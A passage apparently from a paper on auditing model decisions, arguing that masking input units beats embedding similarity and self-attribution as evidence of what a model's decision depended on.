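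Both methods are still useful for choosing which units to test first, because the units they pick matter more on average than random ones. An engineer should then test whether a unit matters by hiding it, along with any other copies of the same evidence.

An audit of a model's reasons needs both criteria, because the auditor has to establish what the decision depended on and then judge whether that was an acceptable basis. Hiding whole units of the input, such as pages, may be too coarse for the first step. If a model rejects a job application and hiding the first page changes the decision, the page mattered, but the cause could be the applicant's exam results or name. To test whether it was the name, the auditor would have to change the name alone and run the model again.

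Neither embedding similarity nor self-attribution is adequate evidence in an audit. Embedding similarity can't distinguish a fair model from a biased one that wrote the same rejection. Self-attribution is riskier, because a model's citation of the exam results looks like a report of what influenced its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg use a similar method, in which a component is trained on human-written explanations to describe a model's decisions, as their example of explanations that are plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful.
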